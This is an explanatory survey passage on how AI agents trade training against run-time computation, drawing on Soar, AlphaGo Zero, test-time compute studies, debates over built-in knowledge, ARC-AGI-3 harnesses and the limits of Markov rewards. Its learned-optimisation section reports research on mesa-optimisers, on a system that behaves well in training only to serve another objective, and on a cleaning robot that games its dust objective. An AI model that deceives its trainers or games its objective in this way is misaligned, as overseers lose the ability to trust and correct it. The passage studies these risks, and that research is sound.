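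An agent that meets a problem it has already solved does not need to work out the solution again. Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom built this idea into Soar. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes a cognitive architecture as the task-independent infrastructure that learns, encodes and applies an agent's knowledge.

Soar stores its long-term knowledge as rules, and the agent acts on them directly when they settle what to do next. When they don't, the agent has reached an *impasse*, and Soar sets up a subgoal to resolve it, usually by searching. Suppose a robot with an order for room 214 reaches a junction and has no rule that favours either corridor. It simulates both, finds that the left one is shorter, and turns left. Soar then traces which facts the result depended on and writes a new rule, called a chunk, to prefer the left corridor at this junction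 when the order is for room 214. The rule applies at any battery level because the simulation never used the battery level. Next time, the robot turns left without searching.

*Soar (A. Newell et al.)* describes chunking as Soar's primary learning mechanism, which converts problem-solving into long-term memory. A single program can therefore move from deliberation towards preparation on Newell's chart as it gains experience. In *Précis of Unified theories of cognition*, Newell (1992) applies Soar both to immediate responses and to puzzles in which people work out which digit each letter stands for.

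Chunks also take time to use, because the agent has to check its rules against the current situation at every step. A chunk that rarely applies can take more time to check than it saves, so the break-even rule applies here too, with the checking time spread over the agent's life. Researchers call this the *utility problem*. *Learning 10,000 Chunks* (1992), by Robert Doorenbos, Milind Tambe and Newell, nevertheless describes a Soar system they built that learned more than 10,000 rules in addition to fewer than 2,000 written by people.

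*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which does something similar with a neural network in place of rules. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of who will win. During training, the program plays against itself. Before each move, it runs 1,600 simulations, guided by the network, to explore where promising moves lead. The search usually produces better move probabilities than the network did, so training adjusts the network to match them and to predict the result of the game. The improved network then guides a better search, which provides better training examples.

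Each round stores some, but not all, of the results of search in the network's weights. Silver and colleagues give the finished program an Elo rating of 5,185 when it searches for five seconds per move, and 3,055 when it plays the network's preferred move without searching. (Elo ratings measure playing strength from game results.) With a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone would be expected to score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. Yet the network's rating is close to the 3,144 of the first AlphaGo, which beat the European champion in 2015 using search. Training had replaced roughly all of the earlier program's run-time search, and adding search to the better network still made it much stronger.

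### Exchange rates between training and run time

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured the trade-off between training and run-time computation in Hex, a board game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of the board. He trained many AlphaGo Zero-style agents on small boards and gave them different amounts of search. For every tenfold increase in training computation, he could cut the computation per move about fifteenfold without losing strength, until almost no search was left.

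We can use this rate to see how a developer should divide a budget. Let *T* be the computation spent on training, *R* the computation per move and *N* the number of moves the agent will make in its lifetime. Keeping strength constant, *R* is proportional to 1/*T*^1.18, because 10^1.18 is about 15. The total *T* + *NR* is smallest when

*T* = 1.18 *NR*

The developer should therefore spend about 54% of the computation on training and 46% on playing. These shares don't depend on how many moves the agent will make, although an agent that will make a hundred times as many should get more training and less search per move. The split holds only over the range where Jones's rate holds, and the calculation gives no extra weight to the time an opponent spends waiting.

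For language models, how well extra run-time computation can substitute for a larger model depends on the difficulty of the question. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, gave a small model extra computation on competition mathematics and compared it with a model about 14 times larger. The small model could revise its answers or generate several and have another model score them. With total computation matched, the small model could beat the larger one on questions it sometimes answered correctly without the extra computation. On the hardest questions, extra run-time computation helped little, and the larger model did better. Choosing the method by question difficulty also made run-time computation more than four times as efficient as generating many answers and picking the highest-scoring one.

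Extra attempts help most when something can recognise a correct one. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a model attempt software repairs up to 250 times each. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250, counting a repair as solved if any attempt was correct. On problems without automatic tests, where a majority vote or a scoring model chose the answer, results stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

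Voting stalls when a model's most common answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, ten attempts include it with probability 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. But if the model gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, voting will tend to pick that answer, and more attempts make this more likely.

Longer reasoning also has limits. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) made a model keep reasoning by replacing the marker that ended its reasoning with the word "Wait". Its score on 30 competition problems rose from 15 to 17 (50% to 57%) and then levelled off. Repeating this too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

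Models can perform worse when they reason for longer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks where this happened. In one, models had to say how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange, and were also given an irrelevant probability about the variety. With more reasoning, some models were more likely to use the probability and answer incorrectly. Other tasks led models to rely on a plausible but irrelevant variable when making a prediction. The results show that further computation can make answers worse even when the delay does no harm, but not how common this is, because the tasks were chosen to cause trouble and developers have since replaced the models.

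### Computing before the question arrives

A language-model agent often has documents, code or an earlier conversation available before anyone asks it anything. Like the delivery robot on its morning patrol, it has *o* before *g*, and it could use the time before *g* arrives to compute.

*Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025) tests this on mathematics problems, each split into a context, which gives the facts, and a question. The model first received the context and wrote down inferences that might be useful later. It then received the question along with these notes, and answered with a limited amount of further reasoning.

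With the notes, the model needed only about a fifth as much computation after seeing the question to reach the same accuracy on two sets of problems, one made from school mathematics and one from a harder competition. Putting more computation into the notes raised accuracy by up to 13% on the school problems and 18% on the competition problems. When ten questions shared a context, the average computation per question fell by a factor of about 2.5, counting each token (a short piece of text) produced while someone is waiting as ten tokens produced beforehand.

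The notes helped most with predictable questions. Lin and colleagues measured predictability as the probability a language model assigned to the question, given the context. If a context lists a shop's sales for each day, the model can predict that someone will ask for the total, but it is unlikely to prepare for a question about which days were prime numbers.

Another test of the method used a programming agent that could study a code repository before it was told which feature to add. When the budget for computation after receiving the task was small, studying the repository first reduced the computation used at that stage by up to about a third. With a large budget, an agent that did all its work after receiving the task could do better, since it could look only at the files it needed.

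### When training produces a searcher

In the systems described so far, people decided that the agent should search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) discusses when training might produce a system that searches even though nobody designed it to.

"Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems" calls a system an *optimiser* if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective that the system represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle well, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimiser, since it searches for weights that score well on the developers' objective. If the resulting network is also an optimiser, the paper calls it a *mesa-optimiser* and its objective the *mesa-objective*.

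Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Choosing one policy out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. Training has *P* bits to spend, and the environment has *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. If the finished system is to supply *x* bits of its own search in each situation, training has to spend *f*(*x*) bits on building the search. It spreads what is left over all *N* situations, whereas the system can direct its whole search at the situation it is in. The best division is

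*x** = the *x* that maximises (*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

where *f*(*x*) can't exceed *P*.

Suppose *P* = 1,000 and each bit of run-time search takes 10 bits away from training, so that *f*(*x*) = 10*x*. A system that puts everything into search gets 100 bits in each kind of situation, however many kinds there are. A system that doesn't search gets 1,000/5 = 200 bits in each if there are 5 kinds, but only 10 if there are 100. The two get the same number of bits when *N* = 10, and the one that searches gets more when *N* is larger. In general, another bit of search is worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than *N* bits away from training.

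Hubinger and colleagues present this as a toy model. Its most important assumption is that the situations have nothing in common. If half of the bits that training used for tuning were useful in every situation, the system that doesn't search would get 500 + 500/100 = 505 bits in each of the 100 situations, compared with the searcher's 100. The formula also gives the best division, which training may not find, because training usually improves a network by small steps and a partly built search algorithm may be no better than none.

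Other factors can push a system towards learning to search or towards storing answers. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a general method for getting through mazes can be much shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. A system might therefore learn to search even if it were trained on only that maze. Memory for intermediate results makes search easier to learn, whereas a penalty on running time favours stored answers. Developers could also reduce the pressure to learn search by training systems on narrow tasks or by building in a search algorithm.

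### A learned objective

A system that searches at run time needs an objective, and training selects that objective only through the behaviour it produces. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its mesa-objective, the objective it has learned to pursue, might be to reach doors or to reach red things, and its behaviour in training would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to reach red things would navigate skilfully to those objects instead of the doors.

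They suggest that training may tend to produce such substitutes because they save computation at run time. A system that pursued the training objective directly would have to work out how each of its actions would affect that objective. Training can do some of this reasoning in advance by giving the system an objective that is easier to check. They compare this with evolution. A child that cared only about reproducing would have to work out that stubbing its toe might slightly reduce its chances of doing so twenty years later. Disliking pain makes that calculation unnecessary.

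The substitute is another conclusion without its premises, like the wet-ground circuit, and it fails when the premises stop being true. One of their examples is a cleaning robot whose objective is to collect as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans well until it discovers that it can vacuum the soil out of a potted plant. A penalty on running time makes a learned search less likely, but if one develops anyway, the penalty favours a quick substitute over the intended objective. They worry most about a system that understands the training objective and behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other objective.

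The argument is hard to test because whether a system is an optimiser depends on what happens inside it, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that no general and precise definition of an optimiser exists. They also say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent objective.

Chess needs less run-time search than some researchers expected when they suggested that a network trained to play it well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to imitate the evaluations of Stockfish, a strong chess program that searches. Without a search program around it, the network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. Stockfish had done the searching in advance, and the network had learned to approximate the results.

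Such networks may still do some looking ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network from Leela Chess Zero, another strong program. In positions with a clear best line, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Changing the activity connected with future moves changed the move the network chose. These results are evidence that the network looks ahead along a likely line, but not that it searches by comparing many plans.

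The puzzle game Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck, is a closer match. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network that could repeat its internal computation several times before each move, without giving it a model of the game or a planning algorithm. The network solved more levels when given extra computing steps before its first move. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a network of this type and found plans for where it would push the boxes. The network extended and revised these plans as it computed, and the researchers could change its behaviour by altering them. It was trained on a very large number of different levels, as Hubinger and colleagues' argument would require, but its designers had also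 chosen a structure that made repeated computation easy.

There is good evidence that agents can learn the wrong objective. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. But the experiment doesn't show that these agents were searching, because an agent that had learned only to run right and jump over obstacles would do the same.

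## How much knowledge should designers build in?

The agents that ran past the coin had learned a rule their developers did not intend. A programmer could have written "go to the coin" by hand, but would also have had to write down everything the agents learned correctly, such as when to jump. Researchers disagree about how much knowledge designers should build into an agent and how much the agent should learn.

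### Independence from the designer

Russell and Norvig measure an agent's autonomy by how little it relies on its designer's knowledge, and they illustrate the idea with two insects. A dung beetle digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If somebody takes the ball away, the beetle still makes the movements of plugging the nest. A female sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes inside to check it, then comes out and pulls the caterpillar in. If an experimenter moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks the burrow again, even after dozens of repetitions. Her plan works only if the caterpillar stays where she leaves it, and she doesn't learn to change the plan when it fails.

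Real wasps may be less rigid. Fred Keijzer points out in *The Sphex Story* (2013) that Jean-Henri Fabre, the naturalist who reported the experiment in the nineteenth century, also found wasps that stopped checking after two or three repetitions.

Russell and Norvig suggest giving an agent some initial knowledge, much as animals are born with reflexes that keep them alive while they learn. An agent with no knowledge would have to act at random until it had some experience.

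Engineers often define autonomy differently from Russell and Norvig. *System Design in the Era of IoT* (Sifakis, 2018) defines it as the capacity to achieve goals without human intervention by adapting to changes in the environment. Suppose programmers wrote rules for a self-driving taxi that dealt with every kind of traffic and weather in one city. If nobody ever had to take over, the taxi would be highly autonomous by this definition but hardly autonomous at all by Russell and Norvig's.

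Where an agent's knowledge came from makes no direct difference once the agent is acting. Suppose one delivery robot has a floor plan from its designers and another has drawn an identical plan on patrol. If builders then move a wall, each robot needs to revise its plan. Either robot can do this if its software updates the plan from observations, but not if its owner has switched learning off.

A floor plan's origin affects which errors it is likely to contain. The designers' plan may show the building as the architect intended it, whereas the patrolling robot has seen the building as it is. But the designers can mark the staircase in advance, so the robot doesn't have to risk a fall to find it.

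### Some assumption has to come first

David Wolpert (1996) proved a *no-free-lunch theorem* for learning, and with William Macready (1997) he proved a similar one for search. The learning theorem shows that all learning algorithms have the same expected error on situations outside their training data, when that error is averaged with equal weight over every possible rule for the right answers.

Suppose a robot has three sensors, each reading 0 or 1, and must learn whether to turn left or right in each of the eight possible situations. There are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. If a teacher shows it the correct turn in six situations, four rules still fit, one for each way of filling in the other two. Whatever the robot predicts for those two, both predictions are correct under one rule, one is correct under two rules, and neither is correct under the remaining rule. It therefore gets an average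 of one out of two correct across the four rules, whether it extends the pattern it has seen or does the opposite.

The search theorem concerns algorithms that look for the best of a finite set of options and never check the same option twice. All such algorithms find equally good options after the same number of checks, on average across every possible way of scoring the options. This comparison doesn't include the time an algorithm spends deciding what to check next.

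Both theorems depend on giving equal weight to every possibility, including the vast majority that have no pattern. Ginsberg's count of universal plans had the same weakness. If the robot's designers know that at most one sensor matters, only 8 of the 256 rules remain. Any two of these disagree in at least four situations, so only one can fit after six examples. The robot will then get the last two situations right.

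The theorems leave open who supplies this assumption. The designers could write it into the program, or the robot could adopt it after a hundred jobs in which only one sensor mattered. But to adopt it, the robot would have to assume that new jobs resemble old ones, and among all possible sequences of jobs, as many break the pattern as continue it. So the agent needs some assumption before it has any experience. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) concludes from Wolpert's theorem that an agent's built-in algorithms can't be reduced to zero. Few people would dispute this, since even an agent meant to learn everything has to be given a way of learning.

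### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that designers should build in only general methods of search and learning. He finds that, over 70 years, these methods have repeatedly outperformed methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. Researchers who put human understanding of chess into their programs lost to massive search in 1997, and the same happened in Go about 20 years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods that used more computation beat programs containing knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, learned features replaced hand-programmed edges and shapes.

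Sutton explains the pattern by the falling cost of computation. Over a typical research project, the available computation hardly changes, so adding human knowledge is one of the only ways to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available. Suppose built-in knowledge lets a program match its rivals' performance using a thirtieth of the computation. If the cost of computation halves every two years, a program without that knowledge will perform as well for the same money after about ten years, since 2^5 = 32.

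But the first program could use the cheaper computation too, and would still be ahead. So Sutton also has to argue that human knowledge tends to complicate programs in ways that stop them from making full use of general methods. He also thinks the knowledge people try to build in, about things like space, objects and symmetries, is endlessly complex. He wants "agents that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

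Rodney Brooks replied about a week later in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that people have moved their ingenuity to other parts of the work instead of removing it. His main example is the *convolutional network*, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so that it can recognise an object wherever it appears. A filter covering 3 × 3 pixels has 9 weights. Learning a separate filter for each of 10,000 positions would take 90,000 weights, and the network would have to see each pattern in every position. Brooks thinks that making a network learn to recognise objects regardless of position, instead of building this in, would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

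Rodney Brooks points out that people still have to choose a network's structure, design its training and label its examples, and he regards labelling as another way of building in knowledge. He also notes that image networks of the time lacked knowledge that people have. One network read a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit. No person would make this mistake, because people know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in different lighting. Brooks wants researchers to compare methods by total cost, including electricity. By his figures, self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts for computing, while a human brain uses 20 watts.

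*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) gave better evidence about convolution by testing a network with much less built-in knowledge of images. The network cut each image into patches and had to learn how they related. After training on about 1.3 million images, it did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size, but with up to 300 million, it did as well or better. This fits Sutton's pattern, since the built-in knowledge helped most when data were scarce. By Brooks's standard, though, the work of collecting 300 million images also counts. A company with only a few thousand photographs of its own would have good reason to choose convolution.

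### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind's game-playing programs are a useful record of built-in knowledge because each one did without something that people had given its predecessor.

| Program | Knowledge removed | Knowledge kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | – | Human games, hand-designed features, rules, board symmetries, tree search | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 |
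| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Human games, hand-designed features | Rules, board symmetries, tree search | Beat the version that played Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Board symmetries, search settings tuned for Go | Rules, grid-shaped inputs, tree search | Beat AlphaGo Zero after three days' training 60–40; also learned chess and shogi |
| MuZero (2019) | Rules within the search | Legal moves in the current position, grid-shaped inputs, tree search | Slightly better than AlphaZero at Go and as good at chess and shogi; also learned 57 Atari video games |

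AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in about 30 million positions from human games, then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned only by playing against itself. Its developers also trained a similar network on human games alone. That network was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day. Learning from human games therefore helped the program early on but limited how well it eventually played.

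AlphaGo Zero also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the game. It learned from all eight versions of each position. Chess doesn't have these symmetries, because pawns move in only one direction, so the designers of AlphaZero left them out for every game, including Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reports that AlphaZero still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. But AlphaZero trained on 21 million games of Go, compared with about 4.9 million for its opponent, and the extra practice may have made up for the missing symmetries. AlphaZero didn't play the strongest version of AlphaGo Zero, which had trained for much longer.

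Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, contained decades of human work, including hand-designed measures of king safety and pawn structure. AlphaZero, which had none of this, won 28 of their 100 games and drew the rest. It examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

Silver and colleagues describe AlphaZero as starting *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate, with no knowledge beyond the rules. Marcus had made a detailed case against such claims. He treats an agent's cognition as a function of four things:

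cognition = *f*(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*)

where *a* stands for its built-in algorithms, *r* for its built-in ways of representing things, *k* for its built-in knowledge and *e* for its experience. A blank slate would have *r* and *k* at zero and *a* close to it. AlphaZero's programmers gave it tree search, convolution, the layout of the board and a perfect simulator of the game. Marcus thought that the program had succeeded partly because people had built in the right things, and objected that it could not learn the rules of a new game.

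With its next program, MuZero, DeepMind answered part of this objection. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, explain that AlphaZero's search used the rules to find the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero learned substitutes for all three uses. One network turned the board, or the recent frames of a video game, into a set of numbers. A second used these numbers and a possible move to predict the next set of numbers and any reward. The third predicted good moves and how well the game would go. The numbers didn't have to describe the board, so long as they led to accurate predictions. MuZero still received a list of legal moves for the current position, but it had to learn which moves were possible later in its search. The search could continue past the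 end of a game, where MuZero had learned to keep predicting the same result.

The learned model was good enough for much longer searches than MuZero had used in training. Each training search in Go took about a tenth of a second, but MuZero still played as well as AlphaZero, which had a perfect simulator, when both searched for up to 10 seconds per move. Search helped much less in the Atari games, where performance stopped improving after about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model may have been less accurate in these games.

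Marcus had expected that a system for both board games and video games would need more built-in machinery than a system for either alone. MuZero learned both kinds without being given their rules, which counts against that expectation, but it kept tree search and convolution, as he would have predicted. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) observes of AlphaZero that a network trained for chess can't play Go well. The method had become more general, but each trained agent still played only one game, which people had chosen.

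None of these steps removed tree search, so the sequence doesn't show what would have happened without it. Marcus admits that his positive case is the weaker part of his argument, because he knew of no systematic study of which built-in knowledge helps across many kinds of problem.

### What fits in a genome

Marcus's other evidence comes from animals. Some can walk within moments of birth, and newborn chicks appear to recognise faces. He points out that it can be safer for an ability to be built in even when an animal could learn it, since a baby ibex learning on a cliff could be killed by a mistake.

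Anthony Zador (2019), in *A Critique of Pure Learning and What Artificial Neural Networks Can Learn from Animal Brains*, estimates how much evolution could build into the brain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries 2 bits, and the whole genome can hold 6 billion bits, or about 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 connections. Identifying the neuron at the other end of each connection takes about 37 bits, so a complete list would take about 3.7 × 10^15 bits. That is around 600,000 times what the genome could hold, even if it encoded nothing else.

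The genome of the small worm *C. elegans* has enough capacity to list every connection between its neurons. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, which take roughly 63,000 bits to list, while its genome holds about 200 million bits.

The genomes of larger animals are too small to list every connection in the brain, so they must instead contain rules for growing and adjusting it. Zador calls this limit the *genomic bottleneck*. A rule as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies about 4 million connections in a grid of a million neurons. Listing those connections would take about 80 million bits. Zador suggests that the bottleneck favours rules that are useful in many circumstances, and he thinks that most animal behaviour depends more on innate wiring than on clever learning algorithms.

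The arithmetic shows that a genome can't specify arbitrary connections, but it doesn't show how much of the brain's organisation comes from wiring rules and how much from experience. This is because a short rule can produce elaborate innate behaviour, just as a few lines can describe a universal plan for millions of arrangements of blocks.

The biological case for keeping built-in knowledge compact doesn't carry over directly to machines. An animal can't pass on the connections it formed during its life through its genome, but a company can copy a trained network exactly into every robot it sells. Zador's list of connections would fill about 460 terabytes, which is a lot to store in a robot but not impossible.

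### The factory and the wild

In *Doing for robots what nature did for us*, Kaelbling (2020) distinguishes learning "in the factory" from learning "in the wild", which happens after a customer has received the robot. She began working on robot learning after spending weeks programming a robot to drive down a corridor, changing the program each time it crashed. She had learned how to get down a corridor using sonar, and she decided that in future the robot should do the learning.

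She now imagines a factory whose robots must make tea in any kitchen. As with bounded optimality, the best program is the one with the best average results across the houses the robots may go to, with extra weight on avoiding disasters if the makers want it. The makers can write very specific instructions if the houses are almost identical, but the more the houses vary, the more the robots have to find out for themselves. There is therefore a right amount of knowledge to build in, although nobody may know how to find it.

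Kaelbling argues that researchers should judge the two kinds of learning differently, because in the wild every mistake counts. Suppose one robot breaks its first 5 cups and then 5% of the rest, while another breaks its first 300 and then only 1% of the rest. The second robot ends up with the lower breakage rate, but it has broken more cups in total until each robot has handled about 7,300, which would take ten years in a household that uses two cups a day.

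In the factory, the robot can break the 300 cups in simulation. Engineers often know enough about a job to write a simulator but not enough to write a good program for the robot. Learning then works like a compiler that turns the simulator into a program, and the important measures are how much computation this takes and how good the program is. The makers can also divide the cost among all the robots they sell. But factory learning can prepare the robots only for what the simulator includes, and a real kitchen may have a kettle that nobody simulated.

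Kaelbling rejects both building in nothing and programming everything by hand. A robot that started learning from nothing in a kitchen would ruin it, and engineers aren't clever enough to write the whole program. Her model for a compromise is convolution, in which designers supply the structure and the network learns the weights. She would like about ten more mechanisms of this kind, and her candidates include reasoning forwards and backwards with a model and treating the world as made of objects. Some of these overlap with what Sutton wants designers to leave out, but he is concerned with which research succeeds over decades, whereas she is concerned with a factory that has to ship working robots.

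### The same model in different harnesses

Designers can also build structure into a language-model agent through its harness. Recent results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much difference this can make. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the agent has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives the model's scores with two harnesses. The standard harness, used for every company's models, carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The other uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

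| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap is large at every level. The harness lets the model keep more of its own work but contains no facts about the games. Both features changed at once, so the comparison doesn't show which matters more.

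An earlier experiment helps explain why such features help. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping a model's reasoning between actions, and condensing the record of its moves when it grew too long, raised the score of the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, with a sixth of the output. The official harness discarded the reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every time, using only a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of that record once the text grew too long. Keeping the reasoning mainly avoids repeated computation, while condensing the record preserves information that the model could not recover by computing more later.

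OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but it also explains that it trains them with their earlier reasoning available, so the official harness put Sol in an unfamiliar situation. Part of the improvement may come from matching the harness to the training, and a model trained to rely on its own notes might gain less. ARC Prize treats the standard harness as the fair way to compare models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8% in a like-for-like comparison, so the model had also improved greatly.

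Other companies have reported similar gains from their harnesses. Strands Agents claims a score of 99.95% for its harness with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scores 30.16% on the leaderboard. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and it doesn't show which part of the harness made the difference.

In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues varied the harness one part at a time while testing GPT-4 Turbo on 300 software repairs. The model completed 11.0% of them with an ordinary command line and 18.0% with an interface designed for it. Removing the interface's special editing command lowered the score to 10.3%, and showing the model whole files instead of 100 lines at a time lowered it to 12.7%. With a search tool that presented results one by one, the model completed 12.0%, fewer than the 15.7% it completed with no special search tool. Some of these differences amount to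 only a dozen or so repairs, and the model is now old, but the results suggest that adding a tool can make an agent worse.

Astra can build some of its own tools. When ARC Prize tested it in a more elaborate harness that let it run code, it wrote map readers, search programs and planners for individual games. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict patrols. The designers supplied a place to run code, and the agent worked out at run time which programs the game required.

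Developers are also starting to automate the design of harnesses. Guo and colleagues describe Meta-Harness, a system that searches possible harness configurations. If Sutton is right, such searches will eventually find better harnesses than people design by hand. People would still have to choose which configurations to search and how to measure success.

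## Can a task be fully specified before the agent acts?

Measuring an agent's success requires a definition of success that the agent or its training can use. In reinforcement learning, this is usually a reward function. The *reward hypothesis* is that people can express any goal as maximising the expected sum of a reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examined this hypothesis for *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state.

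### What a reward can express

Abel and colleagues define a task in three ways. It can be a set of acceptable policies. It can be an ordering of policies, such as excellent ones, good ones and ones to avoid. Or it can be an ordering of sequences of states and actions, such as preferring to reach the goal safely within 30 steps over reaching a halfway point within 20. For each definition, they prove that there are tasks no Markov reward function can express.

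Their smallest interesting example has two states and two actions, and accepts only policies that take a different action in each state. Suppose a cleaning robot goes back and forth between a kitchen and a bathroom with a red cloth and a blue one. The owner doesn't mind which cloth belongs to which room, as long as the robot never uses the same one in both. The robot visits the rooms in the same order whatever it does, so its total reward is an amount *K* for its choice in the kitchen plus an amount *B* for its choice in the bathroom. Whatever these amounts are,

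[*K*(red) + *B*(blue)] + [*K*(blue) + *B*(red)] = [*K*(red) + *B*(red)] + [*K*(blue) + *B*(blue)]

The left side is the sum of the two acceptable policies' scores, and the right side is the sum of the two unacceptable policies' scores. The sums are equal, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones.

The owner can fix this by including in the state which cloth the robot used last. There are then four states instead of two, and the owner can give one point for each change of cloth. The owner could also keep the two states and let the reward depend on the robot's history. A *reward machine* does this by keeping a small record of past events and basing the reward on it. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that reward machines can express an ordering like the one for the cloths, and so can linear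 temporal logic, a language for statements such as "the robot will eventually reach the lab". But linear temporal logic can't express some orderings that Markov rewards can.

The owner might not need any of this, because a reward for red in the kitchen and blue in the bathroom would produce acceptable cleaning, although it would wrongly treat the opposite arrangement as a failure. The limit concerns tasks in which the right choice in one state depends on the choice in another. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies can be the full set of best policies for some Markov reward only if it contains every policy that can be made by choosing from a list of allowed actions in each state. "Always go in the same direction" fails this test, because a policy that goes north from one square and east from the next mixes two acceptable policies but is not itself acceptable.

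Designers can check whether a particular task in any finite environment has a suitable reward by using an efficient algorithm from Abel and colleagues, which finds such a reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. People don't choose tasks at random, so these results don't show how often the problem arises in practice.

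They also prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Suppose rewards depend only on where a robot is, and the robot should press the left-hand button, which leads to the lab in one building and to the store room in another. The right-hand button does the reverse. The lab then has to be worth more than the store room in the first building and less in the second. Rewarding the button press itself would solve this case, but not some others. Someone who doesn't know where the agent will work may therefore be unable to write the right reward in advance.

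### Circumstances nobody wrote down

A more expressive language doesn't help an author who has forgotten something. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions with contracts between people. In economics, a *complete contingent contract* specifies what each party must do in every possible circumstance. For "take this coffee to room 214", it would have to cover a broken lift, a freshly mopped floor, a fire alarm and a recipient who has gone home. The number of cases grows exponentially, as it did for universal plans.

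Real contracts leave most of this out because people can't foresee everything, and writing clauses for what they can foresee takes time. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) gives similar reasons for incomplete rewards: designers have limited foresight, engineering is expensive, some requirements may be impossible to implement, and designers often plan to revise the reward later.

Incomplete contracts still work because law and culture supply implied terms. A human courier who finds someone mopping the corridor will walk round them, although nobody told them to. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that researchers build AI systems that can fill gaps in the same way. This would move part of the specification to design time, since the owner can leave out "don't knock anyone over" only if the makers have already dealt with it. Some implied terms are local, though. A hospital and a warehouse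 have different customs about who may open which door, and the makers may not know where a robot will work.

### A stated reward as evidence

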